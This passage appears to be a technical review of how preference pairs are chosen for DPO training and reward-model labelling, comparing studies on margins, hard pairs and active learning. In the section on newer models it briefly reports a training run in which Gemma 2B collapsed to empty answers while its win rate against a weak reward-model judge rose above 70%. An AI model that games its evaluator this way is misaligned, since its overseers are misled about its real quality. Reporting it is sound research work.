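Chen and colleagues also followed individual pairs through training. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds each. In the Pythia run they show in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs by the point of lowest validation loss. The training loss still kept falling, mostly because the margins grew on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

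A short formula explains how this can happen. Let $c$ be the amount by which the reference model favours the rejected response:

$$c = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)$$

The policy ranks the pair correctly once its own log-likelihood gap reaches zero. The gap must therefore rise by $c$, which corresponds to an implicit margin of $\beta c$. In terms of the loss, the ranking is correct if and only if

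$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \leq -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

For the earlier pair, with reference log-likelihoods of −120 (chosen) and −100 (rejected), $c$ is 20. With a beta of 0.1, $\beta c$ is 2, so the loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.13 before the ranking flips. At an implicit margin of 1, halfway to the flip, the loss is already 0.31, less than half its starting value.

DPO's training signal weakens as a pair's margin grows, because DPO multiplies the pair's gradient by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.12 at a margin of 2. The weight on this pair has therefore dropped by about three quarters just as its ranking is about to change. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction.

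Even perfect training might not fix the pair. Chen and colleagues show that if a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers the chosen response, the ideal policy raises the log-likelihood gap by

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

If three out of four raters prefer the chosen response and beta is 0.1, the ideal change is 11, so the gap would go from −20 to −9 and stop there. With the beta of 0.01 that Diwan and colleagues use, the ideal change is 110, which is more than enough to flip the ranking. The loss would also only have to reach 0.60 for the flip, although the log-likelihood gap must still move by 20.

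The formula uses summed log-likelihoods, so many of the pairs it identifies as hard are just pairs with a long chosen response. In one of Chen and colleagues' hardest examples, a conversation about choosing a VPN, the chosen response is a long paragraph of advice, the rejected one is "You're welcome", and $c$ is 457.6. The trained model's average loss on this pair was 3.05, far above the starting value, so training had moved the model away from the label. They also noticed that hard pairs were generally much longer than easy ones, and that the chosen response in easy pairs was usually clearly better.

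### How a gap can be informative when its sign is not

A large likelihood gap can mark a clear preference without showing which response is preferred, because both good and bad answers can be improbable. A garbled answer is improbable, and so is a terse, correct one if the model expects several paragraphs. Repetition is easy to predict, so a bad answer can also be more probable than a good one. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example from two sets of commonsense questions, where highly redundant answers had a lower perplexity than good, direct answers from GPT-4o.

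A wide gap therefore indicates that the two responses are of different kinds. In UltraFeedback, which draws its models at random, it often means that models of very different ability wrote them. Two responses of different kinds are more likely to differ in quality than two similar ones. The direction of the gap depends on whether the better response is also the more predictable one.

The two findings are compatible, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 50 of 100 pairs are clear and 50 are near-ties, and the gap is wide in 40 of the clear pairs and 10 of the near-ties. Keeping only the pairs with wide gaps raises the share of clear pairs from 50% to 80%. But the model might still assign the chosen response a higher likelihood in only 22 of those 40 clear pairs, an accuracy of 55%.

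If this explanation is right, Diwan and colleagues' threshold removes ambiguous pairs but keeps both the pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly by a wide margin and the pairs that it badly misranks. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the misranked pairs include many of those that DPO is least likely to correct. They can still be useful, because a model can evidently write better answers without ranking more pairs correctly, and vice versa. In Chen and colleagues' Pythia experiments, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

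Diwan and colleagues did not train on the two groups separately, so their results don't show whether the misranked pairs increased the gains or reduced them. The gains are still some evidence against using ambiguous pairs, at least for models of this size on UltraFeedback.

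## Why might hard pairs teach a model more, and do they?

Qi and colleagues (first posted August 2025, revised 2026) propose training only on the tenth of a dataset with the smallest implicit margins, which is roughly the opposite of what Diwan and colleagues' results suggest. They reason that a model should have most to learn from pairs whose two responses it can't yet tell apart. They support this with arguments from the DPO gradient and from entropy, and with experiments on four datasets.

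### The gradient and entropy arguments

Training adjusts a model's parameters by following the gradient of the loss. For a single pair, Rafailov and colleagues give the gradient of the DPO loss as

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta \; \sigma(-\text{margin}) \; \big[g_c - g_r\big]$$

Here $g_c$ is the gradient of the chosen response's log-likelihood under the policy, and $g_r$ is the gradient of the rejected one's. The bracket gives a direction for moving the parameters that makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected response less probable. The factor $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ is the pair's weight, which scales the move and shrinks as the margin grows. When Rafailov and colleagues left out the weight, the model could degenerate. Qi and colleagues conclude that pairs with small margins contribute most to learning.

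Their entropy argument starts from the Bradley-Terry model, under which a margin implies a probability $p = \sigma(\text{margin})$ that a judge prefers the chosen response. The entropy of the label measures how unpredictable the judge's choice is:

$$H = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

Entropy peaks at 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5, where the margin is zero. Labels on such pairs are the hardest to predict and so, the argument goes, the most informative.

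The table applies both arguments to the four invented pairs from earlier.

| Pair | Implicit margin | Weight in the gradient | Entropy of the label (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (easy) | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| D (fairly easy) | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| B (ambiguous) | 0.1 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| C (misranked) | −2.5 | 0.92 | 0.39 |

The gradient and entropy arguments put pairs in the same order when margins are positive, but not when they are negative. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives the slope of the weight as $-\sigma(-m)\,\sigma(m)$ for a margin $m$. This is negative everywhere, so the weight keeps rising towards 1 as the model's ranking gets worse, whereas entropy peaks at zero. Pair C has almost twice the weight of pair B, yet by entropy it is less informative than D, which the model ranks correctly. Choosing pairs by weight therefore selects the most badly misranked ones, while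 choosing by entropy selects the ambiguous ones.

Entropy is also the wrong measure for a pair that already has a label. It averages the surprise over the two labels a judge might give, which helps when choosing which pairs to pay people to label. Once the label is known, its surprise is $-\log \sigma(\text{margin})$, which is the DPO loss and equals 0.64 for B and 2.58 for C. If we use this surprise instead of entropy, the argument also implies that misranked pairs teach the most. But a surprising label is worth learning from only if it is right. If C's label is wrong, the pair's large weight makes the damage worse.

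### The rest of the gradient

Both arguments are based only on the margin and leave out the bracket. Take a pair made of two copies of the same response. Its margin is zero, its entropy is 1 bit and its weight is 0.5, yet the model learns nothing from it, because the two terms in the bracket cancel. Similarly, when the responses in a real pair open with the same words, the gradients of the shared opening cancel, and only the text from the first difference onwards has any effect.

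*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* works this out for a simplified policy, in which the log-ratio to the reference model is a weighted sum of a response's features, minus a constant for the prompt. If $v$ holds the weights on the features and $\delta$ is the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected responses, then

$$\text{margin} = \beta \, v^\top \delta, \qquad \text{change in } v = \eta \, \beta \, \sigma(-\text{margin}) \, \delta$$

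where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A margin near zero can thus arise because the responses barely differ, in which case $\delta$ is small and so is the update. It can also arise because the responses differ greatly in ways that the model hasn't yet learned to reward or penalise, and then the update is large. Only pairs of this kind have much to teach, and a small margin can't identify them.

The size of the bracket also depends on how probable the responses are. The gradient of a log-probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability itself. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that updates are therefore stronger for responses to which the model already assigns low probability. Two pairs with identical margins can thus move a model by very different amounts. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*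 (2025) treats the weight and the log-probability gradients as separate sources of variance in training. It argues that the gradients can be erratic on a complex prompt even when one response is plainly better, and that sorting pairs by how distinguishable the responses are does not address this.

A large update is useful only if it goes in a helpful direction. The influence function that Zhang and colleagues use takes this into account. In simplified form, the influence of a training pair on the validation loss is

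$$\text{influence} \approx \beta \, \sigma(-\text{margin}) \, \big\langle g_{\text{val}}, \; g_c - g_r \big\rangle$$

where $g_c - g_r$ is the bracket from the DPO gradient, $g_{\text{val}}$ is the direction that would improve performance on the validation pairs, and the angle brackets measure how well the two agree. If they disagree, the influence is negative, and a larger weight makes it more so.

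Zhang and colleagues computed influences for 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, using 3,000 others for validation. In a Llama model of about 1 billion parameters, influence rose with the implicit margin, with a correlation of 0.67. If influence depended mainly on the weight, which falls as the margin rises, pairs with small or negative margins would have had the most influence. The easier pairs must therefore have aligned much better with the validation direction.

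This is evidence against the gradient argument, but it has limits. The model had already trained on the pairs being scored, which inflates their margins. The validation labels also came from GPT-4, like the training labels, so a pair that taught something GPT-4 tends to overlook would appear to have low influence. And the pairs with the highest influence were not the best ones to train on.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) takes a similar view, arguing from theory alone that near-tied pairs weaken the signal relative to the noise and pull the policy in incompatible directions. Pairs about matters of taste could easily do this, since one label might reward brevity and the next penalise it.

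A large weight doesn't guarantee that a model learns the pair, either. For the conversation about choosing a VPN, Chen and colleagues report a loss that corresponds to a weight of about 0.95, nearly twice the starting value, but the model still moved away from the label.

### Whose margins are they?

The weight in the formula depends on the model being trained and starts at 0.5 for every pair. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) gives the gradient at this point as $\beta/2$ times the gradient of the log-likelihood gap, so pairs differ in the first update only through the bracketed term.

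How far the weights spread out during training depends on beta. Gao and colleagues, who use a beta of 0.01, count a pair as learned once its margin stays above 0.4. The weight at that margin is 0.40, so a pair that has just been learned keeps four fifths of its initial weight. With a beta of 0.1, the same shift in log-likelihoods would give a margin of 4 and a weight of 0.02. The gradient argument for preferring small margins is therefore much weaker at small betas.

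Qi and colleagues use margins from a separate selector model, which others had already aligned with several rounds of DPO, rather than from the model in training. A pair with a margin of −5 under the selector therefore starts with a weight of 0.5, like every other pair. The selector's margins could still be useful if the same pairs are hard for both models, but the formula gives no reason to expect that.

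A low margin from an aligned model means that the model's ranking of the pair still contradicts the label after preference training. The pair may show something the model didn't learn in training, or the label may be wrong.

This matters because Qi and colleagues rank pairs by signed margin and start from the lowest. If the selector misranks more than a tenth of a dataset, the hardest tenth contains only misranked pairs and no ambiguous ones. That is likely on most preference data, given how often annotators disagree. In that case, the experiments test whether it helps to train on pairs that an aligned model gets wrong, but they can't test the claim that labels near a margin of zero are the most informative.

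### Training on the hardest tenth with DPO

Qi and colleagues used four datasets: Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), with 385,000 pairs based on Reddit votes, and three synthetic sets, Skywork (77,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (61,000) and RLHFlow (100,000). For each dataset, they ran DPO separately on the hardest 10%, a random 10% and the full set. Every run started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from the Tülu 3 project that had been instruction-tuned but not trained on preferences. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 as length-controlled / raw. Before DPO, the model scored 2.57 / 2.16.

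| Dataset | Hardest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.92 / 16.74 | 16.58 / 15.49 | 17.84 / 16.52 |
| Skywork | 20.56 / 19.38 | 19.60 / 18.57 | 18.13 / 17.54 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41 / 19.52 | 17.53 / 17.49 | 18.44 / 16.82 |
| RLHFlow | 19.85 / 19.44 | 18.57 / 18.13 | 18.74 / 17.93 |

The hardest tenth of the pairs beat the full dataset in seven of the eight comparisons and lost the remaining one by 0.03 points. Taken at face value, this means that the other nine tenths of the data was useless or harmful.

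This result is less striking when compared with training on random subsets, a comparison missing from Diwan and colleagues' experiment. On Skywork, a random tenth of the data also beat the full dataset, with a length-controlled score of 19.60 against 18.13. Choosing hard pairs raised the score to 20.56, so about 60% of the gain over the full dataset came from using less data, regardless of which pairs were kept. Random tenths beat the full dataset in four of the table's eight comparisons. Training on the full dataset was evidently a weak baseline here, perhaps because ten times as many updates with the same settings let the model overfit.

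Comparing the hard pairs with the random tenth is a fairer test of hardness. The hard pairs won all eight of these comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.0 points, but it is hard to tell whether this is more than luck. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* gives a standard error of 1.3 points for a DPO-trained Llama 3 model with a win rate of 16.8% on the same benchmark. The difference between two such models would have a standard error of up to about 1.9 points, though probably somewhat less because both answer the same 805 prompts. None of the eight differences is convincing alone, and Qi and colleagues report only one score per setting, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

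The agreement between datasets is better evidence. The two win rates for each model come from the same answers, so they count as one comparison, which leaves four in total. If hardness made no difference, hard pairs would win all four by chance about one time in sixteen.

Equal-sized subsets have also given the opposite result. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang and colleagues split UltraFeedback into three levels by the difference between the GPT-4 scores and used DPO to train Llama 3 8B separately on 5,000 pairs from each level. The pairs with the largest score differences gave the best win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and those with the smallest gave the worst. Both results could be correct, because pairs with nearly equal scores are ambiguous to GPT-4, whereas Qi and colleagues mostly select pairs that a language model misranks.

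### Training reward models on the hardest tenth

Qi and colleagues also trained separate reward models, starting from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and tested them on RewardBench, where the results were weaker. The table shows accuracy in percent and, for Skywork, includes scores on RewardBench's four categories.

| Training data and score | Hardest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
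| SHP, total | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 |
| UltraFeedback, total | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 |
| RLHFlow, total | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 |
| Skywork, total | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| Skywork, Chat | 88.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 |
| Skywork, Chat-Hard | 77.9 | 64.3 | 68.9 |
| Skywork, Safety | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.1 |
| Skywork, Reasoning | 61.4 | 63.4 | 83.5 |

Hard pairs beat random pairs in total score on every dataset, but they beat the full data only on SHP, by half a point. On Skywork they improved the Chat-Hard score by 9 points over the full data and almost 14 over the random tenth. In Chat-Hard pairs, the worse answer is easily mistaken for the better one, so this is the paper's best evidence that hard pairs teach something specific. A reward model trained on many deceptive pairs apparently gets better at recognising them.

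On the same dataset, Reasoning fell from 83.5% to 61.4%. All five methods that kept a tenth of Skywork, including random choice, scored between 61% and 64%, so hardness isn't the main cause of the drop. Judging mathematics and code seems to need more examples than a tenth of the dataset provides. On RLHFlow, however, the hard pairs scored 69.9% on Reasoning against 75.6% for the random tenth, so hardness may have lowered the score there.

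Qi and colleagues describe the totals as averages, but they don't match the plain averages of the four categories. Plain averages would put the hardest tenth ahead of the full data on SHP, UltraFeedback and RLHFlow, and behind it only on Skywork. On every dataset, the hard pairs did better than the full data on Safety and worse on Reasoning, so which does better overall depends on how the categories are weighted.

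### The comparison with Selective DPO

One baseline, Gao and colleagues' Selective DPO, takes the opposite approach and removes the pairs with the highest held-out loss. In Qi and colleagues' DPO experiments, its length-controlled win rate was no higher than that of random selection on any dataset, and it was about 2 points lower on Skywork.

Qi and colleagues' baseline differs from the method Gao and colleagues define. Gao and colleagues rank pairs by average held-out loss, keep the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback and train on them from easy to hard. Qi and colleagues describe the baseline as choosing pairs with a "large policy margin and low reward model uncertainty", but the original method doesn't measure reward model uncertainty. They also limit the baseline to 10% of the data, as they do every other selection method. The easiest tenth of a dataset may well be too easy, but Gao and colleagues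 never recommended using so little.

### Length, selector model and share of data

Length could account for at most about a quarter of the reward model's gain over random selection on Skywork. The selected pairs were about 7% longer than average, but a reward model trained on the longest tenth of pairs scored 73.0%, compared with 71.9% for a random tenth and 75.9% for the hardest tenth.

Qi and colleagues also repeated the selection with two other selector models. The reward models scored 74.9% with a Gemma 2 selector of 2 billion parameters and 75.0% with Tülu 3, so all three selectors beat random choice by at least 3 points. They infer that a pair that is hard for one model is generally hard for others. Gao and colleagues' finding that different models learn pairs in similar orders supports this, but Zhang and colleagues found that the pairs worth selecting differ between models, more so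 across model families than within one. Similar final scores don't show that the selectors found the same pairs hard, because different selections can be equally good. The comparison also covers only reward models. The paper doesn't include the natural test of the gradient argument, which would be to score pairs with Tülu 3's own margins and then train Tülu 3 on them with DPO.

The method takes 83 minutes on Skywork, most of it spent on scoring. Training on the full dataset takes 126 minutes, so if training time is proportional to the number of pairs, training on a tenth takes about 13 minutes and scoring takes the other 70. A random tenth would need only the 13 minutes of training, and it accounts for more than half of the length-controlled gain on Skywork.

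The most revealing check varied the share of SHP that they kept for training a reward model.

| Hardest share of SHP | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench total (%) | 62.8 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 70.8 | 69.8 | 69.9 | 70.1 |

From 10% upwards the scores stay within 1.3 points of each other, so the 10 to 15% that Qi and colleagues report as the best share is not much better than larger shares. The drop at 5% is far larger. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain it, since 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and the hardest 10% of UltraFeedback gave a score of 73.3% with only 6,100. The hardest 5% of SHP are the pairs that the selector misranks most badly, and they have the largest weights under the gradient argument, but a reward model trained on them did 6 points worse than one trained on a random 10%. There is no random 5% for comparison, but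 the most likely explanation is that many of the hardest pairs have wrong or arbitrary labels, and that the next 5% contain enough well-labelled pairs to make up for them.

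## Which pairs are worth paying people to label?

Qi and colleagues chose among pairs that already had labels. But a developer with thousands of unlabelled pairs and money for only a few hundred labels doesn't yet know which response in each pair will be chosen. The developer therefore has to rely on the absolute margin, which can't separate easy pairs from misranked ones.

The entropy argument for ambiguous pairs is sounder for unlabelled pairs than for labelled ones, because the judge's choice is still unknown, so labelling an uncertain pair adds information. A buyer can also have several people label an uncertain pair, whereas a finished dataset usually has only one label per pair, which may be wrong.

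### The active-learning loop

In active learning, the current state of a model decides which examples to label next. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, built such a loop around DPO:

1. Draw a large batch of prompts at random.
2. Sample two responses to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Compute the absolute implicit margin of every pair.
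4. Buy labels for the 128 pairs with the largest margins.
5. Reset the policy to its original weights and train it on all the pairs labelled so far.
6. Repeat until the budget runs out.

Every margin is zero on the first pass, so the first 128 pairs are effectively a random choice.

Muldrew and colleagues tested the loop using GPT-4 instead of human labellers. A GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters continued film reviews in a positive tone, and a Pythia model with 805 million summarised Reddit posts. They also tried a variant that first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, meaning those to which the model's sampled responses are least probable on average. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over nine random seeds, against the untrained model for the reviews and a human-written summary for the Reddit posts.

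| Task | Labels bought | Random pairs | Largest margins | High entropy, then largest margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 128 | 67 | 68 | 68 |
| | 256 | 76 | 82 | 81 |
| | 512 | 84 | 87 | 89 |
| | 768 | 88 | 90 | 92 |
| Reddit summaries | 128 | 51 | 52 | 53 |
| | 256 | 55 | 56 | 55 |
| | 384 | 55 | 58 | 59 |
| | 512 | 56 | 60 | 59 |

The 6-point gain on film reviews at 256 labels is more than six times its standard error, and the 4-point gain on summaries at 512 labels is between two and three times its standard error. On summaries, 384 labels on wide-margin pairs did at least as well as 512 on random ones. The saving applies only to labels. For the film reviews, each round generated 8,000 responses to get 128 labels.

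### Large margins or small ones?

A few months later, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and gave it a first round of DPO, using 10,000 UltraFeedback examples for both steps. The resulting model wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 new instructions, which makes 28 possible pairs per instruction. A selection rule can choose which pair to use for each instruction, which instructions to use, or both. The reward model PairRM labeled the pairs.

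At both levels, pairs with the smallest margins gave the best win rates on AlpacaEval 2, followed by random pairs and then pairs with the largest margins. When Yang and colleagues selected among instructions, the 15,000 pairs with the smallest margins beat all 20,000, while the 15,000 with the largest margins did worse. They then ran three rounds with 5,000 labels each. Choosing the smallest margins improved the policy in every round. Choosing at random helped for the first round or two, then the win rate fell.

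They also varied how many instructions each round used. Decreasing the number from 15,000 to 5,000 gave a final win rate of 13.5% with GPT-4 as judge, compared with 12.1% for increasing it from 5,000 to 15,000. An early round shapes the policy that writes all the later responses, which may be why using more instructions early helped, though the difference is small.

Muldrew and colleagues justify large margins by the gradient: if the label contradicts a confident model, the pair gets a large weight. But the label may also agree with the model, and then the weight is tiny. Let $m$ be the absolute margin and $q$ the chance that the label goes against the model. The expected weight is

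$$q\,\sigma(m) + (1-q)\,\sigma(-m)$$

The expected weight exceeds 0.5, the weight of a tied pair, only if $q$ is above one half, meaning the model is wrong more often than right on the pairs it is most confident about. If its probabilities are accurate, the expected weight falls from 0.5 at a margin of zero to 0.39 at 1 and 0.09 at 3. Yang and colleagues' policy judged its own responses poorly, agreeing with the labels on 61 to 63% of the wide-margin pairs and 54 to 55% of the narrow-margin ones. But it still agreed with the labels more than half the time on the wide-margin pairs, so the gradient argument does not favour large margins.

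The argument has another problem in Muldrew and colleagues' loop. They reset the policy before each training run, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, whatever its margin was when they selected it. They found that their rule selected many pairs on which the model was confidently wrong, but a rule that seeks extreme margins will also select pairs on which the model is confidently right.

Yang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the starting point. Muldrew and colleagues started with a policy trained on no preference data and bought only a few hundred labels, while Yang and colleagues' policy had already trained on thousands of pairs. This explanation is plausible because margins from a barely trained model are weak evidence of which labels it already predicts. It explains why small margins might not help early on, but not why large ones do. Neither study tested why, but responses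 with a wide margin between them may simply differ in substance, which would make them easier for GPT-4 to compare and give the model more to learn.

Yang and colleagues used PairRM as the labeller, and it can label near-ties consistently where people would disagree. They also treat every label as equally expensive, though they acknowledge that some pairs take people more effort to judge. Their experiment therefore leaves out the two main drawbacks of paying people to label ambiguous pairs.

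### Tests on newer models

The case for large margins has not held up well. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the entropy-then-margin rule with random choice on newer models of up to 7 billion parameters, using the same number of labels for each. The next table shows the runs in which a GPT-5 model both labelled the pairs and judged the results. The figures are percentage win rates against the model before DPO, averaged over three seeds.

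| Prompts | Labeller and judge | Trained model | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7 | 49.0 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5 mini | Qwen2.5 7B | 58.1 | 51.6 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5 nano | Qwen2.5 7B | 53.4 | 49.1 |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5 mini | Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5 | 78.5 |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1 | 66.4 |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5 mini | Gemma 2B | 68.5 | 65.1 |

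Oh and colleagues report little or no benefit from selection, but with these judges it did worse than random choice in all six comparisons. In two of them, the model trained on selected pairs did no better than the starting model. Selection also lengthened each cycle of labelling and training from 9 seconds to 181.

With weaker reward models as judges, some runs collapsed. In one, Gemma 2B eventually answered all 16 sampled prompts with an empty string while its win rate rose above 70%. Selection prevented most such collapses on the harmlessness prompts, but on UltraFeedback with the weakest judge, Llama 3.2 lost 9.4 points of average benchmark accuracy with selected pairs and gained 1.1 with random ones. Oh and colleagues didn't test small margins, so their results are evidence against Muldrew and colleagues' rule but not for Yang and colleagues' alternative.

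Other successors have dropped the absolute margin. In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) score an unlabelled pair by the difference between the gradients of its two implicit rewards, which is the part of the DPO gradient that the margin leaves out. They discount directions that labelled pairs already cover, so a pair much like those scores low. They report better results than earlier selection methods on several models and datasets. The method requires a gradient for every response, which they compress to about 8,000 numbers to make the calculation feasible.

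A database-conference paper goes back to likelihoods. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (a different team from the one that introduced the loss difference), score a pair by the current policy's log-likelihood of the rejected response minus that of the chosen one. High scores therefore go to badly misranked pairs. The score needs a label, so it can't decide which pairs to label. Their method, DOTA, uses it to decide which prompts to try next:

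1. Group the prompts into clusters whose pairs are likely to get similar scores.
2. Sample some prompts from a few clusters, generate responses and have a reward model label them.
3. Train on these pairs and compute the average score of each cluster.
4. Favour clusters with high averages, plus a bonus for those sampled rarely.

DOTA matched the results of training on all the prompts with about a third of the computation, on models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The theory behind the score is less convincing. The paper resets the reference model often enough to keep implicit margins near zero, so every pair has a weight of about one half. It then concludes that a larger log-likelihood gap means a larger gradient. But the gradient depends on how quickly the gap changes as the parameters change, and the size of the gap doesn't determine that. The score also sums over tokens, so it tends to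 favour pairs with a long chosen response. The spread across clusters may matter as much as the score.

### When the labellers disagree

A policy can be unsure about a pair because it hasn't learned what people prefer, or because people don't agree. A label helps in the first case, but in the second it is close to random, and a rule that looks for margins near zero will keep selecting such pairs. Disagreement is common. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) puts typical agreement between labellers at 60 to 75%.

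Bayesian active learning tries to separate the two cases by using several models that all fit the existing labels. If model $k$ of $K$ gives the first response a probability $p_k$ of winning, and $\bar p$ is the average of these probabilities, the expected information from a label is

$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k} H(p_k)$$

where $H$ is the entropy from the previous section. The first term is the total uncertainty about the label. The second is the part that would remain even if we knew which model was right. Suppose every model says 50%. The total is 1 bit, the remainder is 1 bit, and the label is worth nothing. Now suppose half the models say 95% and half say 5%. The average is still 50%, but each model has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so the label is worth 0.71 bits because it shows which half to believe. The absolute margin of a single model can't distinguish these pairs reliably.

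Early attempts to use this score for preferences did no better than random choice. Melo and colleagues attribute this to the highest-scoring pairs often being so similar that one label would have been enough for many. They added a term that favours prompts unlike those already labelled, and needed 33% fewer labels than random choice on one set of human preferences and 68% fewer on another. Because the labels came from people, this result is more relevant to someone paying for labels than experiments that used PairRM or GPT-4. However, the method was shown to improve predictions of preferences, which doesn't guarantee better responses.

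Separating the two kinds of uncertainty is also difficult in practice. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) separated them for emotion labels, and its noise estimates had a correlation of about 0.5 with annotator disagreement on validation data. But when the same models chose what to label next, selection by the Bayesian score collapsed, while selection by plain entropy or at random remained stable. Raters' tastes may also differ, a problem that *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) raises about crowdsourced labels for simulated control tasks. If half the raters firmly want short answers and half firmly want long ones, all the models may predict 50%, and the score will treat a real division of opinion as noise.

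### What the labels are for

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give the strongest theoretical case for labelling near-ties. They place a confidence interval around the reward difference of each pair. If the interval includes zero, the pair needs more labels; otherwise, the winner is already clear. The width of the interval doesn't affect this decision. They prove that a rule of this kind is close to the best possible for predicting the preferred response correctly for every pair.

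Near-ties are expensive to label when the aim is to find which response most raters prefer. If raters split 52 to 48, establishing the majority from that pair alone takes about 2,400 labels at the usual 95% confidence. Labels on similar pairs reduce the number needed, but a developer who wants a better chatbot may not care which response the majority prefers, since either would do.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested the two aims side by side in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they collected responses from 30 open models and used an ensemble of small reward models to predict each response's quality, along with the uncertainty of that prediction. Different rules then chose one pair per prompt for a language model to label. The table shows the gains from training Tülu 3 8B on each set of pairs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The DPO column averages the gains on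 AlpacaEval 2 and three other benchmarks, which test maths, instruction-following and truthfulness.

| Rule for choosing the pair | DPO, average gain | Reward model, gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two responses that are both likely to be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Likely best against likely worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
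| Largest plausible difference in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Paying for labels on the most uncertain comparisons worked worse than random choice for DPO and slightly better for the reward model, though that gain was just under the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. Pairs with a large predicted difference in quality worked best for both, and training on 5,000 to 10,000 of them produced a better policy than training on 60,000 random pairs. Much of the DPO gain came from AlpacaEval 2, but pairing the likely best response with the likely worst also beat random choice on the other three benchmarks.

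These results don't support Muldrew and colleagues' rule, although both favour large differences. Melikidze and colleagues use a predicted external margin, and their 30 models range from very weak to strong, so large differences in quality are easy to find. Two responses from the same policy may hardly differ in quality even when the implicit margin is large. The wider pool is also expensive to generate, since 30 responses to each of 60,000 prompts come to 1.8 million. The method therefore suits buyers whose labels cost much more than computation.

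## What happens when the pairs a model finds hardest are removed?

Qi and colleagues keep the pairs with the lowest margins and discard the rest. Gao and colleagues do nearly the reverse, discarding the pairs with the highest held-out loss and training on the others. Their method, Selective DPO, appeared at ICML in July 2025. They argue that pairs differ in difficulty, that training on the hardest ones makes a model worse, and that larger models can handle harder pairs. Their evidence that difficulty is stable is much stronger than their evidence that it depends on a model's size.

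### Do models learn pairs in the same order?

Gao and colleagues tested whether difficulty scores stay consistent across training runs, since a score that changed with every run would be of little use. They reused the 40 runs and 300 test pairs from their comparison of held-out loss with the learned step. The ten runs for each model differed in their random seeds and in the sample of UltraFeedback used for training. Pairs that a model learned early in one run were mostly learned early in its other runs, and the order was similar across the four models.

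Held-out loss, which gives nearly the same ranking, also picked out largely the same pairs as the hardest half.

The stable order means that a pair's difficulty isn't just a result of which other pairs share its batch, but it doesn't explain why the pair is hard. A mislabelled pair would also be learned late in every run, because the other pairs train the model towards the opposite preference. All 40 runs also drew their training pairs from UltraFeedback, so they shared any quirks in GPT-4's labels.

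Simpler measures don't explain the order either. Gao and colleagues divided pairs into three levels by held-out loss and compared their response lengths, GPT-4 ratings, and scores from the reward model ArmoRM. Hard pairs tended to have longer responses and more negative reward margins, but the three levels overlapped so much that none of these measures could replace the loss. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, however, reports a clear correlation between GPT-4's rating differences and the losses that Gao and colleagues released. Both findings may be right, since a correlation can be clear across a large dataset but too weak to sort individual pairs.

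### What easy and hard pairs look like

Gao and colleagues show nine pairs from Argilla-7k, a curated set of about 7,000, ranked by difficulty with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. In the three easiest, the chosen response does the task, while the rejected one sounds like an excited toddler, with giggles and bounces written between asterisks. A model presumably needs few updates to learn to avoid that style.

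The next three come from around the 60% mark, where the model's performance starts to fall as training moves on to harder pairs. Their labels look right, but the tasks need skill. One is to add an eight-digit number to a fifteen-digit number, and another is to translate from Japanese into Filipino.

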